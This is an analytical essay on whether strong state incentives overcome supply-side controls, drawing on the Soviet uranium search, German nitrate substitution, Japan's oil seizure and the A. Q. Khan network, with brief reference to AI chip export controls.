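# Does a strong incentive lead states to obtain scarce inputs for dangerous technologies despite controls?

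## What does it mean to say that an incentive alone is enough?

A supply-side control makes an input to a technology harder to get. Examples are export bans, inspections of buyers, and buying monopolies, in which one buyer takes up the supply so that rivals cannot. The United States and its allies have used such controls since the 1940s to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, and used them during the Cold War to keep advanced microelectronics from the Soviet bloc. In October 2022 the United States began using them to keep the most powerful AI chips from China. Demand-side measures, such as security guarantees, threatened sanctions and treaty norms, give a state reason to want the technology less, or at least not to pursue it.

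Many people doubt that supply-side controls can stop a determined government. They argue that it will smuggle the input, make it, replace it or take it by force, so the control will achieve little apart from lost sales. This argument is serious but hard to judge as stated, because it combines several claims that need different evidence.

### Fissile material and AI chips

The fissile material that explodes in a nuclear weapon is either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the variant that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and weapon designers generally want around 90 per cent. Enrichment raises that share, today mostly with gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. Nuclear reactors produce plutonium, which a chemical plant must then separate from the spent fuel. According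 to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig defined the kinds of foreign help that matter most to a bomb programme as weapon designs, weapons-grade fissile material, and plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium.

AI chips are processors that carry out a very large number of multiplications at once. Developers link thousands of them in data centres to train and run AI models, and the processing capacity this provides is called compute. Because chips differ in power, analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One unit is the compute of a single H100, a chip the American company Nvidia released in 2022. Compute has no threshold comparable to the few tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium that are enough for a bomb, because more chips allow larger models, more experiments and more users.

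### The argument and its three claims

The argument against controls is that they make an input more expensive and harder to get but don't remove the reason for wanting it. A government that fears for its survival can tax, borrow, draft scientists, use its intelligence services and keep trying for twenty years. It needs only one supplier to evade the control, while the states enforcing it must keep every supplier compliant the whole time. Meanwhile, technical knowledge spreads. The control may even help its target by protecting domestic producers from foreign competition and convincing ministers that the input matters.

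Braun and Chyba (2004) make a version of this argument for nuclear weapons in *Proliferation Rings*. They described how Pakistan, North Korea, Iran and Libya came to trade nuclear and missile technology among themselves, and warned that such networks, if unchecked, would eventually make export controls moot because their members would no longer need firms in richer countries. Sceptics of controls rely on the same mechanism, but Braun and Chyba wanted tighter controls together with stronger demand-side measures.

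Written out, the argument contains three claims:

- A state with a strong incentive will try to get the input.
- It will succeed.
- It will succeed in time, and in the quantity it needs.

A state that tries to obtain a scarce input can fail, or can get it too late or in too small a quantity to be useful. Much confusion comes from treating evidence that a state tried as evidence that it succeeded, or from assuming that any smuggling is enough to meet the state's needs.

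If an incentive alone is enough, a state that has it will obtain the input regardless of its skill, mineral deposits, allies or the punishment it expects. This is a much stronger claim than saying that a strong incentive makes success more likely, which few people dispute. The weaker claim is also no argument against controls, since controls may reduce the chance of success by just as much.

Research on nuclear weapons gives some reason to doubt the ambitious version. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) observed that states seeking the bomb rarely build a programme alone, and that other states, firms and illicit networks help them. Kroenig, in *Importing the Bomb*, used data on sensitive nuclear transfers and found that foreign help was an important factor in which states acquired the weapons, and that domestic capacity also mattered. The political scientist Gheorghe, whose work has been discussed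 on the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF, argues that would-be nuclear powers got foreign support more easily early in the Cold War than during détente or after the Soviet collapse. If she is right, an equally motivated state would have got further in 1955 than in 1995.

None of this is decisive. Suppliers may prefer to help states that are already far along and very determined, so some of the apparent effect of their help may be due to the incentive. A pattern across many states also doesn't show whether a particular government that was refused help would have succeeded another way given ten more years.

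The claim that states will try fails if states with a strong incentive made no attempt. Testing it requires a measure of incentive that doesn't depend on the state's behaviour, such as whether it has a hostile neighbour with nuclear weapons. Inferring a strong incentive from the attempt itself would make the claim true by definition. The claim that states will succeed fails if a state tried, went on wanting the technology, and still did not get it. A government that gave up its programme when an ally offered protection doesn't meet this test, because its case provides evidence about demand-side measures but little about controls. The claim that states will get enough of the input in time fails if it arrived after the state needed it or in amounts too small for the purpose. Testing this requires some knowledge of the purpose and the deadline, which governments seldom publish.

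Governments that expect to fail may never try, which leaves no failed attempt to record. A list of known attempts therefore over-represents states that thought they were likely to succeed, and a high success rate on that list would overstate the effect of an incentive.

### Political and economic incentives

A political incentive is the security, power or standing that a government expects from the technology. An economic incentive is the profit or growth that a firm, a broker or a state expects from having or selling the input. The argument above is about governments and relies mainly on political incentives, but the people who move the goods often do it for money.

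Brokers and governments respond to controls differently. Suppose a component costs 100 on the open market and buyers behind an embargo will pay 150. A broker who can get it across the border now earns 50, less the cost of transport and risk, on a trade that earned almost nothing before. Tightening the embargo raises the margin further, until the risk of prison or ruin outweighs it. At that point a broker may well stop, but a government that believes its survival is at stake may carry on at a loss for years.

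An observer also cannot infer a government's incentive from its firms' incentive, or the reverse. Firms may smuggle an input that their government does not particularly care about, or would even prefer them to buy at home. In such cases, heavy smuggling shows that the trade is profitable. This matters a great deal for AI chips because most of their buyers are companies.

It is less clear why states supply others. Kroenig (2009), in *Exporting the Bomb*, found that suppliers' strategic characteristics best explained which states gave sensitive nuclear assistance, and found no support in the data for economic explanations. The exchange between Pakistan and North Korea does not fit this finding neatly. As Braun and Chyba reconstruct it, largely from unnamed officials, Pakistan was short of hard currency and traded centrifuge blueprints and components for missile technology. Pakistan plainly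 had a strategic motive, since missiles are a military good, but its lack of money seems to have shaped the deal. One deal cannot overturn a finding about many, but it suggests that strategic and economic incentives are harder to separate in practice than in theory.

### The routes round a control

Circumvention means getting or using a controlled input despite the control, by any route. The quickest route is usually diversion, in which a permitted buyer passes the goods on to a forbidden one. For example, a trading company in a third country places an ordinary order, lies about the final customer, and ships the goods onward. Diversion takes little technical skill, but it requires goods that are easy to move and hide, and middlemen willing to take the risk.

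Producing the input at home is slower and requires engineers, plants and often machines that are themselves controlled, so a state may still have to get around controls. Substitution replaces the controlled input with another input or another process. For example, after a 1994 agreement with the United States froze its plutonium production, North Korea seems to have sped up a small research effort on uranium enrichment, with Pakistani help. Braun and Chyba note that, at the time they wrote, North Korea denied having such a programme.

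A state can also seize the input or the territory it comes from, or rent access to the input abroad. For example, a company barred from importing AI chips can pay to use chips in a foreign data centre, so that only data crosses the border. Renting is less secure than owning, because the owner can end the contract and the owner's government can order an end to it. Fissile material for a bomb cannot be rented, because the bomb uses it up.

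Germany's replacement of Chilean nitrate with home-produced compounds in the First World War is probably the best-known case of substitution. Explosives such as TNT need nitric acid, which manufacturers in 1914 made mainly from saltpetre (sodium nitrate) mined in Chile. *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)* (Travis, 2015) quotes the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald's 1903 warning that a power able to close Chile's few harbours could leave its enemy almost incapable of fighting. In 1913 Chile supplied about 116,000 of the 222,500 tons of nitrogen that Germany consumed. The new Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia from hydrogen and the nitrogen in the air, supplied 4,000 tons. Direct deliveries from Chile ended when the Royal Navy defeated a German squadron off the Falkland Islands on 8 December 1914. In January 1915 the government agreed with the chemical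 firm BASF on a huge expansion of ammonia production, with a state subsidy of six million marks, and in May BASF began to make concentrated nitric acid from ammonia. For much of the war, however, German munitions relied on an older product, cyanamide, a compound of calcium, carbon and nitrogen that could also be turned into ammonia. Even in 1918 the firm Hoechst, a large user of cyanamide, made 375 tons of nitric acid a day, while BASF made 140. By then Germany was producing 650 tons of synthetic ammonia a day.

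Germany had a very strong incentive to replace Chilean nitrate, and the substitutes kept its army supplied with munitions for almost four years. Bastias Saavedra, in *Nitrate Production in Latin America*, repeats a judgement that without synthetic nitrogen the shortage of munitions would have cost Germany the war by 1915. But Germany already had the beginnings of this industry before the war. BASF had been making ammonia at its Oppau works since September 1913, and the cyanamide factories were older still. The retreating Belgian army had also left more than 20,000 tons of saltpetre at Antwerp, which helped to fill the gap while the new plants were built. Travis adds that no other country could match what the German chemists did, though the Allies, who still had Chilean nitrate, had less need to. Without the ten years of research before 1914, Germany might well have collapsed in the spring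 of 1915 despite having the same incentive.

Japan turned to seizing oil in 1941 after other ways of getting it had fallen short. The government had begun a seven-year plan for synthetic fuel in 1937 and had built up an oil reserve. According to *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy*, a Japanese account of the period's war planning, it had also hoped to obtain oil peacefully from the Netherlands East Indies, today's Indonesia, but the Dutch refused the economic concessions it sought. On 26 July 1941, after Japanese troops had moved into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. *Choke Hold* (Wolborsky, 1994) estimates that the order cut off 80 per cent of Japan's oil imports and left a reserve of 43 million barrels, which would last less than two years. According to *Japan's Decision for War*, by the US Army historian Morton, Admiral Nagano told the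 Emperor that the fleet had enough oil to fight for a year and a half. A State Department document explains that Washington had held back from an oil embargo because it would tend to push Japan towards force against British or Dutch possessions. In December Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor to protect its southward advance. It began the conquest of the Indies in January 1942 and held all the oil fields on Borneo, Java and Sumatra within two months. Technicians travelled with the troops, and by the end of 1943 they had brought crude output back to 76 per cent of its 1940 level.

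Tankers had to carry the oil to Japan across thousands of kilometres of open sea, and in late 1943 the US Navy made them the top target for its submarines. By the end of 1944 American forces had sunk two-thirds of the tanker fleet, and by April 1945 imports had stopped, as Wolborsky describes. Japan tried to get the oil and succeeded in taking the wells, but it did not get as much oil, or for as long, as its strategy required. Submarines and aircraft caused that shortfall. The embargo had failed to restrain Japan and had helped to bring on the war. A peacetime export ban is not backed by such force, so neither the German nor the Japanese case can show directly how well one works.

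### A simple decision rule

A small piece of arithmetic helps to keep the considerations apart. It is an illustration, and nobody should mistake it for a model of how cabinets think. Suppose that a state tries to get a controlled input if

p × V − C − S > 0

where p is the chance of success, V the value of the technology to the state, C the cost of getting the input and S the punishment it expects. Let V be 100, p be 0.5, C be 30 and S be 10. The result is 50 − 30 − 10 = +10, and the state tries. If its rivals credibly threaten a heavier punishment, so that S rises to 30, the result is −10 and it does not.

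Supply-side controls act mainly on C and p, making the input more expensive and the attempt less likely to succeed. Demand-side measures act on V and S. A security guarantee lowers the weapon's value to its owner, a threatened sanction raises the expected punishment, and a treaty norm may do some of both. The two categories overlap somewhat, since an inspector who checks buyers also makes punishment for cheating more likely.

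| Change | V | p | C | S | Result | Does the state try? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0.5 | 30 | 10 | +10 | Yes |
| Heavier threatened sanction | 100 | 0.5 | 30 | 30 | −10 | No |
| Control that raises the cost | 100 | 0.5 | 45 | 10 | −5 | No |
| Control that lowers the chance | 100 | 0.3 | 30 | 10 | −10 | No |
| Security guarantee | 70 | 0.5 | 30 | 10 | −5 | No |
| Heavier sanction, stronger incentive | 150 | 0.5 | 30 | 30 | +15 | Yes |

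The last row shows what the sceptic gets right. Rearranging the rule shows that a state tries whenever V is greater than (C + S) / p, so as long as success is possible at all, some value of V is high enough to produce an attempt. But the attempt may still be likely to fail. With p at 0.05 and C and S both at 30, a state with V at 1,300 is above the threshold of 1,200 and will try, but it will fail nineteen times in twenty. A sceptic can reply that such a state would also spend more, which often improves its chances. How much they improve depends on engineers, ore, allies and suppliers, which wouldn't matter if the incentive alone were enough.

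The rule ignores how other states might respond. An ally that detects a weapons programme may offer new guarantees, and an enemy may bomb the plant. Chicago Policy Review's *Advancing the Study of Nuclear (Non)proliferation* (2017), drawing on a literature review by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, describes a shift in research on nuclear proliferation from separate lists of supply and demand factors towards the conflict and cooperation among the states involved. The rule also assumes that a state's leaders agree. Morton reports that in the summer of 1941 Nagano advised dropping the alliance with Germany and Italy and coming to terms with Washington, while the army thought there was enough oil to fight.

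The zero on the right-hand side represents the assumption that a state loses nothing by doing nothing. But a control can make doing nothing worse, and so provoke the act it was meant to prevent. Japan's leaders, for example, expected the embargo to drain their fleet month by month. If a government values doing nothing at −40, it will prefer an attempt it values at −10, and a heavier threat may not deter it.

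The rule's most serious omission is delay. A control can aim to deny a state the technology permanently, or to make the state get it later and at higher cost. The rule predicts only whether the state will try, so it cannot distinguish a programme that delivers in three years from one that delivers in fifteen. Those twelve years may be the whole purpose of the control, because the states that run it can use them to build defences, negotiate, or wait for a different government. Everybody agrees that the Soviet Union eventually got the bomb, so historians of its search for uranium argue about the length of the delay.

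Delay can also affect whether a state starts at all. If the technology in the first row of the table loses 8 points of value each year, a control that adds five years lowers V from 100 to 60 and the result to −10, so a state that foresees this does not start. A falling stockpile instead pushes a state to act sooner. On 24 September 1941, the chiefs of staff of Japan's army and navy, citing the shortage of supplies among other reasons, asked for a decision on war by 15 October.

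How much a year's delay matters also depends on the input. A country's neighbours will still take its bomb seriously if it arrives ten years late. An AI chip that arrives three years late still works, but by then companies that were free to buy chips are training their models on much faster ones.

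## Did control of the world's uranium delay the Soviet bomb?

In June 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to try to buy up uranium across most of the world, and made General Leslie Groves its chairman. Groves also directed the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb. He wanted the Trust to secure ore for that programme and keep it from other countries, especially the Soviet Union.

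The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, so the Trust did not stop it from getting the weapon. It is harder to tell whether the Trust delayed it, because a shortage of ore was only one of several things holding the Soviet programme back, and the Trust was only one cause of that shortage.

### What the Trust bought and what a bomb needed

To locate the world's uranium, Groves's staff reviewed tens of thousands of documents and compiled information on more than fifty countries, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014). The Trust then bought ore and mineral rights with money from a special account outside the usual auditing. Groves had paid $37.5 million into the account by the time he left in 1947. In 1944 the Trust bought about 1,560 tons of uranium oxide ore from the Belgian Congo. In 1945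 Belgium granted it exclusive rights to the output of the Congo's Shinkolobwe mine, and Brazil and the Netherlands agreed to keep their uranium from the Soviet Union.

The Shinkolobwe mine in the Congo made a near-monopoly on uranium feasible. Its ore was at least 65 per cent uranium oxide, while miners at most sites considered 0.03 per cent good. By the end of 1946 the Manhattan Project had acquired about 9,100 tons of oxide, 68 per cent of it from the Congo.

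The two types of bomb the United States built in 1945 needed different amounts of uranium. The Hiroshima bomb held about 60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which took 8,300 kilograms of natural uranium to make. That much natural uranium contains only about 59 kilograms of uranium-235, so the figure allows for very little waste. Engineers irradiated about 24,000 kilograms of uranium in reactors to produce the Nagasaki bomb's plutonium, which weighed about 6 kilograms.

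The plutonium route also needs a large stock of uranium at the start. In a reactor, splitting atoms of uranium-235 release neutrons, and some of these turn the much more common uranium-238 into plutonium. The reactor makes almost no plutonium until it holds enough uranium to keep the chain reaction going. The Soviet programme took this route for its first bomb. In *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, Medvedev (2015) reports that the programme's scientific head, the physicist Igor Kurchatov, asked for 200 tons of pure uranium metal, with 50 for an experimental reactor and 150 for an industrial one. He had 700 grams of uranium powder left over from before the war. A shortage on that scale would delay the first bomb as well as limit how many could follow.

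Groves (1945) told Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, in a secret letter of 3 December that the Trust nations controlled 97 per cent of the output of the countries then producing uranium, but could not control all of the world's resources. He considered Soviet deposits far inferior and thought the Soviet Union very probably could not use them "unless costs of production are completely disregarded".

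But Groves also estimated in the letter that the Trust nations held only 35 per cent of the large low-grade deposits that might come into use after ten years or more if cost were ignored. The rest were in Russia and Argentina. He assumed that an atomic programme needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium, which reactors can turn into another fissile material. This was just over one per cent of the uranium the Manhattan Project had collected by the end of 1946. A rival could therefore begin with a very small part of the world's supply, and a government willing to pay any price could mine it from low-grade deposits at home.

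### The Soviet search for ore

The Soviet Union had known uranium deposits long before it wanted a bomb, but neglected them for reasons unrelated to foreign controls. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) describes two deposits in Central Asia: Tiuia-Muiun, where a private company began mining for radium in 1908, and Taboshar, which geologists located in 1927. Both had poor ore. The state worked Taboshar only intermittently, and Tiuia-Muiun shut in 1936 after miners hit groundwater. Uranium from such deposits cost ten times as much to extract as any other metal, and officials wanted to see a practical use before they would pay for it. Scientists could not find a use without more uranium for their experiments, and at the end of 1940 they had 1.5 tons.

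Germany's invasion in June 1941 stopped the work. Stalin restarted it in the autumn of 1942, after warnings from a Soviet physicist and from agents in the West, and in November the State Defence Committee, the country's supreme wartime authority, ordered that a uranium industry be created. Mellor describes a large-scale search in 1943 and 1944 that found no new deposits. But in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, a study based on Russian histories published after the Soviet collapse, Shamberg (2001) says that very little prospecting took place in those years. The disagreement matters because a failed search suggests poor geology if it was thorough, whereas a half-hearted search would suggest that finding uranium was a low priority.

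Conditions at the mines suggest that uranium mining was a low priority. In April 1945 the mines had 565 workers, including the builders, and donkeys and the occasional camel carried ore along mountain paths in the Pamirs. By then, Soviet leaders knew a good deal about the Manhattan Project but felt no urgency to speed up their own bomb project, according to a Carnegie Corporation of New York account (1995) of the historian David Holloway's research.

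In December 1944 the NKVD, the secret police under Lavrentiy Beria, took over the mines and began to work them with prisoners. The following spring it counted 430 tons of available ore. Much Soviet ore was only 1 to 2 per cent uranium, according to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005). At that grade, the stock held less than 9 tons of uranium.

The Soviet Union obtained far more uranium from defeated Germany. In May 1945 a Soviet search team there found about 100 tons of uranium compounds. Some had come from the Congo, where the Trust was buying everything it could, and the Germans had taken them from occupied Belgium. The Americans and British had tried to remove Germany's nuclear material and expertise first. *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, an account by Lowenhaupt, a CIA scientist who tracked the Soviet programme, describes how they seized scientists and stocks. They even bombed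 the Auer Company's plant, which was in what would become the Soviet zone and had made uranium metal for the German programme. Auer's specialist Nikolaus Riehl and six colleagues still went to the Soviet Union. At Elektrostal, near Moscow, engineers turned the captured compounds into metal, and on 25 December 1946 Kurchatov started his experimental reactor with 45 tons of uranium. Shamberg judges that domestic ore could not have supplied the reactor.

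The Red Army's advance also gave Moscow access to uranium mines in Czechoslovakia and eastern Germany. Smaller amounts came from Bulgaria and Poland. The table compares these supplies with the output of Combine No. 6, the state enterprise that mined uranium in Central Asia. The tonnages come from Shamberg and are for the uranium contained in ore or concentrate.

| Year | Central Asia (tons) | Eastern Europe (tons) | Eastern Europe's share |
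|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 66 | 209 | 76% |
| 1948 | 136 | 447 | 77% |
| 1949 | 200 | 979 | 83% |
| 1950 | 258 | 1,623 | 86% |

Other figures for total Soviet mining are higher, at 129 tons in 1947 and 183 tons in 1948. Even by those figures, Eastern Europe supplied about 62 per cent of the uranium in 1947 and 71 per cent in 1948.

Producing uranium domestically took enormous amounts of ore and labour. In 1947 Combine No. 6 processed 176,600 tons of ore to get 66 tons of uranium, or almost 2,700 tons of ore per ton. Two tons of the best Shinkolobwe ore would have yielded a ton of uranium. By the beginning of 1950 the Combine employed more than 18,000 people. In 1947 and 1948 another 45,000 or so, most of them prisoners, were building the plutonium complex in the Urals. According to Kirkus Reviews' summary of Holloway's history of the programme, hundreds of thousands of prisoners worked in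 the uranium mines and elsewhere, and the health and safety record was appalling. Stalin's government thus met the condition under which Groves had said Soviet ore would be usable.

The Soviet Union also tried to use less uranium. In December 1945 it founded a laboratory to develop reactors that slow neutrons with heavy water instead of graphite, because such reactors need ten to fifteen times less fuel. But the laboratory completed its first experimental reactor only in April 1949, too late to help with the first bomb.

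### What the forecasters expected

Few people in Washington expected a Soviet test in 1949. Forecasts that treated industrial capacity as the main obstacle were generally less accurate than those that focused on the supply of uranium ore.

Groves, who knew better than anyone how little good uranium the Soviet Union had, based his forecast of a Soviet bomb mainly on Soviet industry. At the end of the war he predicted that the bomb would take twenty years. In *(W)Archives*, a study of the documents behind this figure, the historian Houghton (2014) traces it to Groves's low opinion of Soviet factories and to what American businessmen told him. In May 1945 an official of DuPont, which had built the plutonium plant at Hanford, told him that the Soviets would not live long enough to build one. A vice president of Union Carbide thought they would need at least ten years to build a plant to enrich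 uranium by gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through very fine barriers. In 1948 Groves wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviets could not build a bomb within a decade even if they had received complete blueprints on the day Japan surrendered.

Walter Carpenter, the president of DuPont, made a much better estimate. He thought the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plutonium complex like Hanford if they already had the basic plans. They did learn a great deal from spies and from an official American report of 1945. The Soviet government ordered its complex in September 1946, and the separation plant there delivered its first product in February 1949.

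The CIA's analysts first based their forecasts on a broad judgement of Soviet science and industry, and later gave more weight to uranium ore. The table compares the main forecasts with the date of the first Soviet test, August 1949.

| Forecaster | Made in | Predicted date | Main obstacle | How far out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groves | 1945 | About 1965 | Industry | About 16 years |
| CIA | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 | Science and industry | 4 months to 4 years |
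| CIA | June 1947 | January 1950 at the earliest | Ore | At least 4 months |
| Groves | June 1948 | 1955 at the earliest | Industry | At least 6 years |
| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1953 most probable | Ore and export controls | Almost 4 years |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | January 1951 | Ore | 16 months |

The CIA repeated its estimate of mid-1953 on 24 August 1949, five days before the test. Steury, a CIA historian, thinks analysts had moved towards the later date because they believed the Soviet Union's commercial isolation was working. Western governments had restricted exports of equipment for uranium production since April 1946. Lowenhaupt's account shows that, despite these restrictions, Soviet buyers in New York acquired about three million dollars' worth of goods between late 1946 and mid-1948, apparently for the atomic programme. The goods included the machinery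 for a complete plant to extract radium from uranium waste.

Analysts also discounted better evidence because they trusted the ore figures. At the end of 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a factory at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had begun to make very pure metallic calcium, which can separate uranium metal from its ore. The factory was soon shipping 30 tons a month, enough to produce 60 tons of uranium metal, while the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. The CIA's analysts saw that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors. But they believed, from pre-war geological surveys, that the Soviet Union had only 514 tons of uranium oxide available and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserve, so they concluded that it could not fuel such a project and that the programme was going badly.

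The ore-based forecasts had smaller errors, which is weak evidence that ore was a constraint. The June 1947 estimate came closest partly because it was a lower limit on the time needed, and assumed that Soviet work would from then on keep pace with the Manhattan Project. The size of an error also does not measure how long the bomb was delayed. A forecaster who expected the bomb in 1953 overestimated the effect of the obstacles by four years, since it came in 1949. But without those obstacles, it might have come in 1948.

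Such errors can also waste the time that a control gains. In a foreword to Shamberg's study, Colonel Raymond Franck argues that early American containment policy implicitly assumed a usable Soviet weapon was about a decade away. The Soviet test, the communist victory in China and the outbreak of the Korean War together forced a major review of the policy in 1950.

### What the incentive could and could not buy

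A strong incentive did lead the Soviet Union to make an all-out attempt, but only from August 1945. The United States, a hostile rival, had just used two atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union had none. An observer could have identified this incentive without monitoring uranium mining. Before Hiroshima, Soviet leaders had known that an atomic bomb was possible but had given it little priority.

The attempt succeeded largely because the incentive made the government accept costs that no commercial buyer would have borne. But the incentive does not explain why the Soviet Union held the mines of Saxony and Bohemia. The Red Army had reached central Europe by defeating Germany in a war that Germany had started. If the Soviet Union had ended the war within its old borders, it would have had to rely on uranium from Central Asia, even if it had wanted the bomb just as badly.

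Mines in Central Asia might eventually have supplied enough uranium on their own. Starting from the beginning of 1947, Combine No. 6 had produced the 200 tons that Kurchatov had asked for by the end of 1948, six months after the industrial reactor actually started. Counting the roughly 65 tons of Soviet uranium from 1945 and 1946 would bring that date forward to the middle of 1948. Engineers would still have needed months to turn the concentrate into metal, and the reactor would have needed fresh fuel. By this rough estimate, without captured uranium the Soviet programme might have tested a bomb about a year later than it did. The delay could have been shorter, because a government with no foreign mines would probably have sent more prisoners and machinery to its own.

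This gives considerable support to sceptics of controls. Conquest probably affected the date of the Soviet bomb more than whether there would be one. But the Soviet Union also had its own uranium deposits, though poor ones, a strong school of nuclear physics, a very large territory and a police state that could force people to work in mines. The incentive led it to use these advantages but did not create them. The case therefore shows little about what an equally frightened state without its own uranium could have done.

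### How much time the shortage cost

The uranium arrived in time to meet the deadline that Stalin reportedly set. In memoirs quoted by Shamberg, B. N. Chirkov, the police colonel who ran Combine No. 6, says Stalin told him that the Americans would need about five years to arm their air force with atomic bombs and would then try to dictate terms, so the Soviet Union should have its own bomb by then. Stalin added that Kurchatov had assured the Politburo this was realistic if he could have uranium. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later.

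The uranium shortage may well have limited the size of the Soviet arsenal for longer than it delayed the first bomb. Chernyshev (2025), of the Russian nuclear weapons centre at Sarov, puts the Soviet stock of plutonium at the end of 1949 at 19 kilograms, compared with about 950 kilograms from the American reactors. The Soviet stock was enough for three bombs at 6 kilograms each, while the United States had 235 nuclear weapons. Mellor argues that the Soviet Union reached parity, in the 1970s, only with the help of a large Siberian uranium deposit discovered in 1963. Ore can hardly have been the only limit for so long, though, since the supply had already passed 1,800 tons a year by 1950.

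There is fairly good evidence that the shortage delayed the first bomb. Mellor writes that it stalled the programme in the first years after the war, "but not for long". A review in The New York Review of Books notes that a graphite reactor like the one built in Chicago in 1942 would have needed much more uranium than the Soviets could get during the war. Chernyshev argues that an earlier government decision would hardly have brought the bomb any sooner, because the country lacked natural uranium. His article is a patriotic tribute and his argument excuses Stalin's late start, but the argument fits the NKVD's count of 430 tons of ore.

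Nobody can say how long a lack of uranium delayed the Soviet programme before August 1945, because the programme also lacked political priority in those years. Either problem alone would probably have been enough to hold it back.

The delay is easier to estimate for the sixteen months between Hiroshima and the start of the experimental reactor. A Moscow factory had begun to make sufficiently pure graphite by August 1945, so uranium metal was the main material still missing. The captured German compounds reached the Soviet Union at the end of that year, and engineers took from June to November 1946 to learn to produce the metal. With plenty of ore at the outset they could have begun sooner, though they would still have had to learn the process. The shortage may therefore have delayed the reactor by anything from a few months to about a year in this period, and by sixteen months at most.

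After that, uranium was probably no longer the main obstacle. The Soviet programme took 32 months to get from its first working reactor to its first test, and the American programme took 31, from December 1942 to July 1945. The Soviet industrial reactor started in June 1948, but the plant that separated its plutonium did not begin work until the end of that year, and breakdowns shut the reactor from January to late March 1949. However, Soviet scientists had stolen American designs and knew that a bomb would work, so a lack of uranium may still have kept them from moving faster than the Americans.

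A reasonable estimate is thus that control of uranium in the years after Hiroshima delayed the Soviet bomb by several months to a year and a half. This is inferred from the order of events, and a historian with the programme's fuel accounts could probably narrow the range.

The Trust can account for only part of that delay. The Soviet Union was short of uranium before the Trust existed, largely because it had neglected its own deposits. The Trust added to the delay only if the Belgian owners of the Congo's uranium, or some other producer, would otherwise have sold ore to Moscow in 1945 and 1946. The Belgian owners might have sold for a high enough price, but Belgium was an ally of the United States and Britain, and its government could have blocked a sale even without the Trust.

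## How did later nuclear programmes get controlled technology, and what did it cost them?

Prospectors found uranium in many more countries after the 1940s, so supplier governments turned from guarding ore to guarding the plants that make fissile material from it. In 1945 only a very large industrial state could enrich uranium. The plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed about 12,000 people at its wartime peak and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, according to the nuclear scientist Scott Kemp, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025). The gas centrifuges of the 1960s did the same work with far fewer people and far less power, so a medium-sized or even a poor state could hope to buy or build an enrichment plant and hide it.

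Pakistan, Iraq, Libya and Iran all tried to get controlled technology, and only Pakistan is known to have obtained nuclear weapons. The starting dates and durations in the table come from *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, by the political scientist Hymans. He counts from the leadership's decision to seek the bomb until the first successful test, the first working weapon if there was no test, or the end of the project.

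| State | Decision | Years | Main route to enrichment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 1972 | 18 | Stolen designs, parts bought through front companies | Weapons by about 1990, tests in 1998 |
| Iraq | 1982 | 9 | An older method built largely at home, and centrifuges with foreign help | War ended the project in 1991 |
| Libya | 1970 | 33 | A complete centrifuge plant bought from smugglers | Gave up in 2003 |
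| Iran | 1985 | 26 by 2011, unfinished | Smuggled technology, then production at home | Large capacity, no known weapon, military strikes in 2025 and 2026 |

Three of the four states had motives that an outsider could have seen without knowing about their nuclear work. Pakistan lost a war to India in 1971, along with more than half its population, and India exploded a nuclear device three years later. Iraq and Iran fought each other from 1980 to 1988, Iraq used chemical weapons in that war, and Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Libya's motive is harder to measure. Muammar Qaddafi had enemies in Israel and the United States, and the United States bombed Libya in 1986. He also plainly wanted standing in the Arab world. But no neighbour threatened Libya's existence as Pakistan's leaders thought India threatened Pakistan's.

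### Pakistan

The United States pressed other countries not to help Pakistan separate plutonium, one of the two routes to a bomb. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* suggests that Pakistan may for that reason have concentrated on the other route, uranium enrichment. If so, the pressure worked against the plutonium route, but Pakistan substituted enrichment.

The substitute was available largely because a Dutch laboratory hired Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, in the early 1970s. The laboratory worked for the Dutch partner in Urenco, an enrichment company set up by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. In 1974 Khan got access to classified centrifuge designs. He took what he had learned back to Pakistan and built a network of foreign suppliers to equip its programme. At an event hosted by Carnegie, the researcher David Albright said that most of these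 companies contributed unwittingly. Khan misled them about what they were supplying and for whom.

Pakistan also had China's help. At the same event, Kroenig said that China, worried about India, had given Pakistan a bomb design, help with enrichment and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. The uranium was the finished input that supplier governments most wanted to keep from new nuclear states, and Pakistan did not need smugglers to get it. Pakistan's success is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of what a determined buyer can do alone. Its incentive may explain why it asked China for help, but China's rivalry with India is a much better explanation of why China agreed.

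Even with stolen designs, willing or careless suppliers and Chinese help, Pakistan needed about eighteen years to build a working weapon. It did not test one until 1998, 26 years after deciding to build the bomb. For about sixteen of the eighteen years, Pakistan had no working weapon even though India had already shown that it could set off a nuclear explosion. The bomb still came early enough to matter because Pakistan fought no major war with India in that time, but this was luck that its leaders could not have foreseen in 1974.

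### The A. Q. Khan network

By the late 1980s Khan and his associates were offering other governments the technology they had gathered for Pakistan. Carnegie's account lists these offers. They offered Iran 2,000 centrifuges in 1987, but Iran bought only a few. One of Khan's associates tried to sell designs to South Africa in 1989, but its government thought the price was too high. In the 1990s Khan sold Libya a plant of 6,000 centrifuges, a factory for making more, and a weapon design. North Korea received designs, machines and parts.

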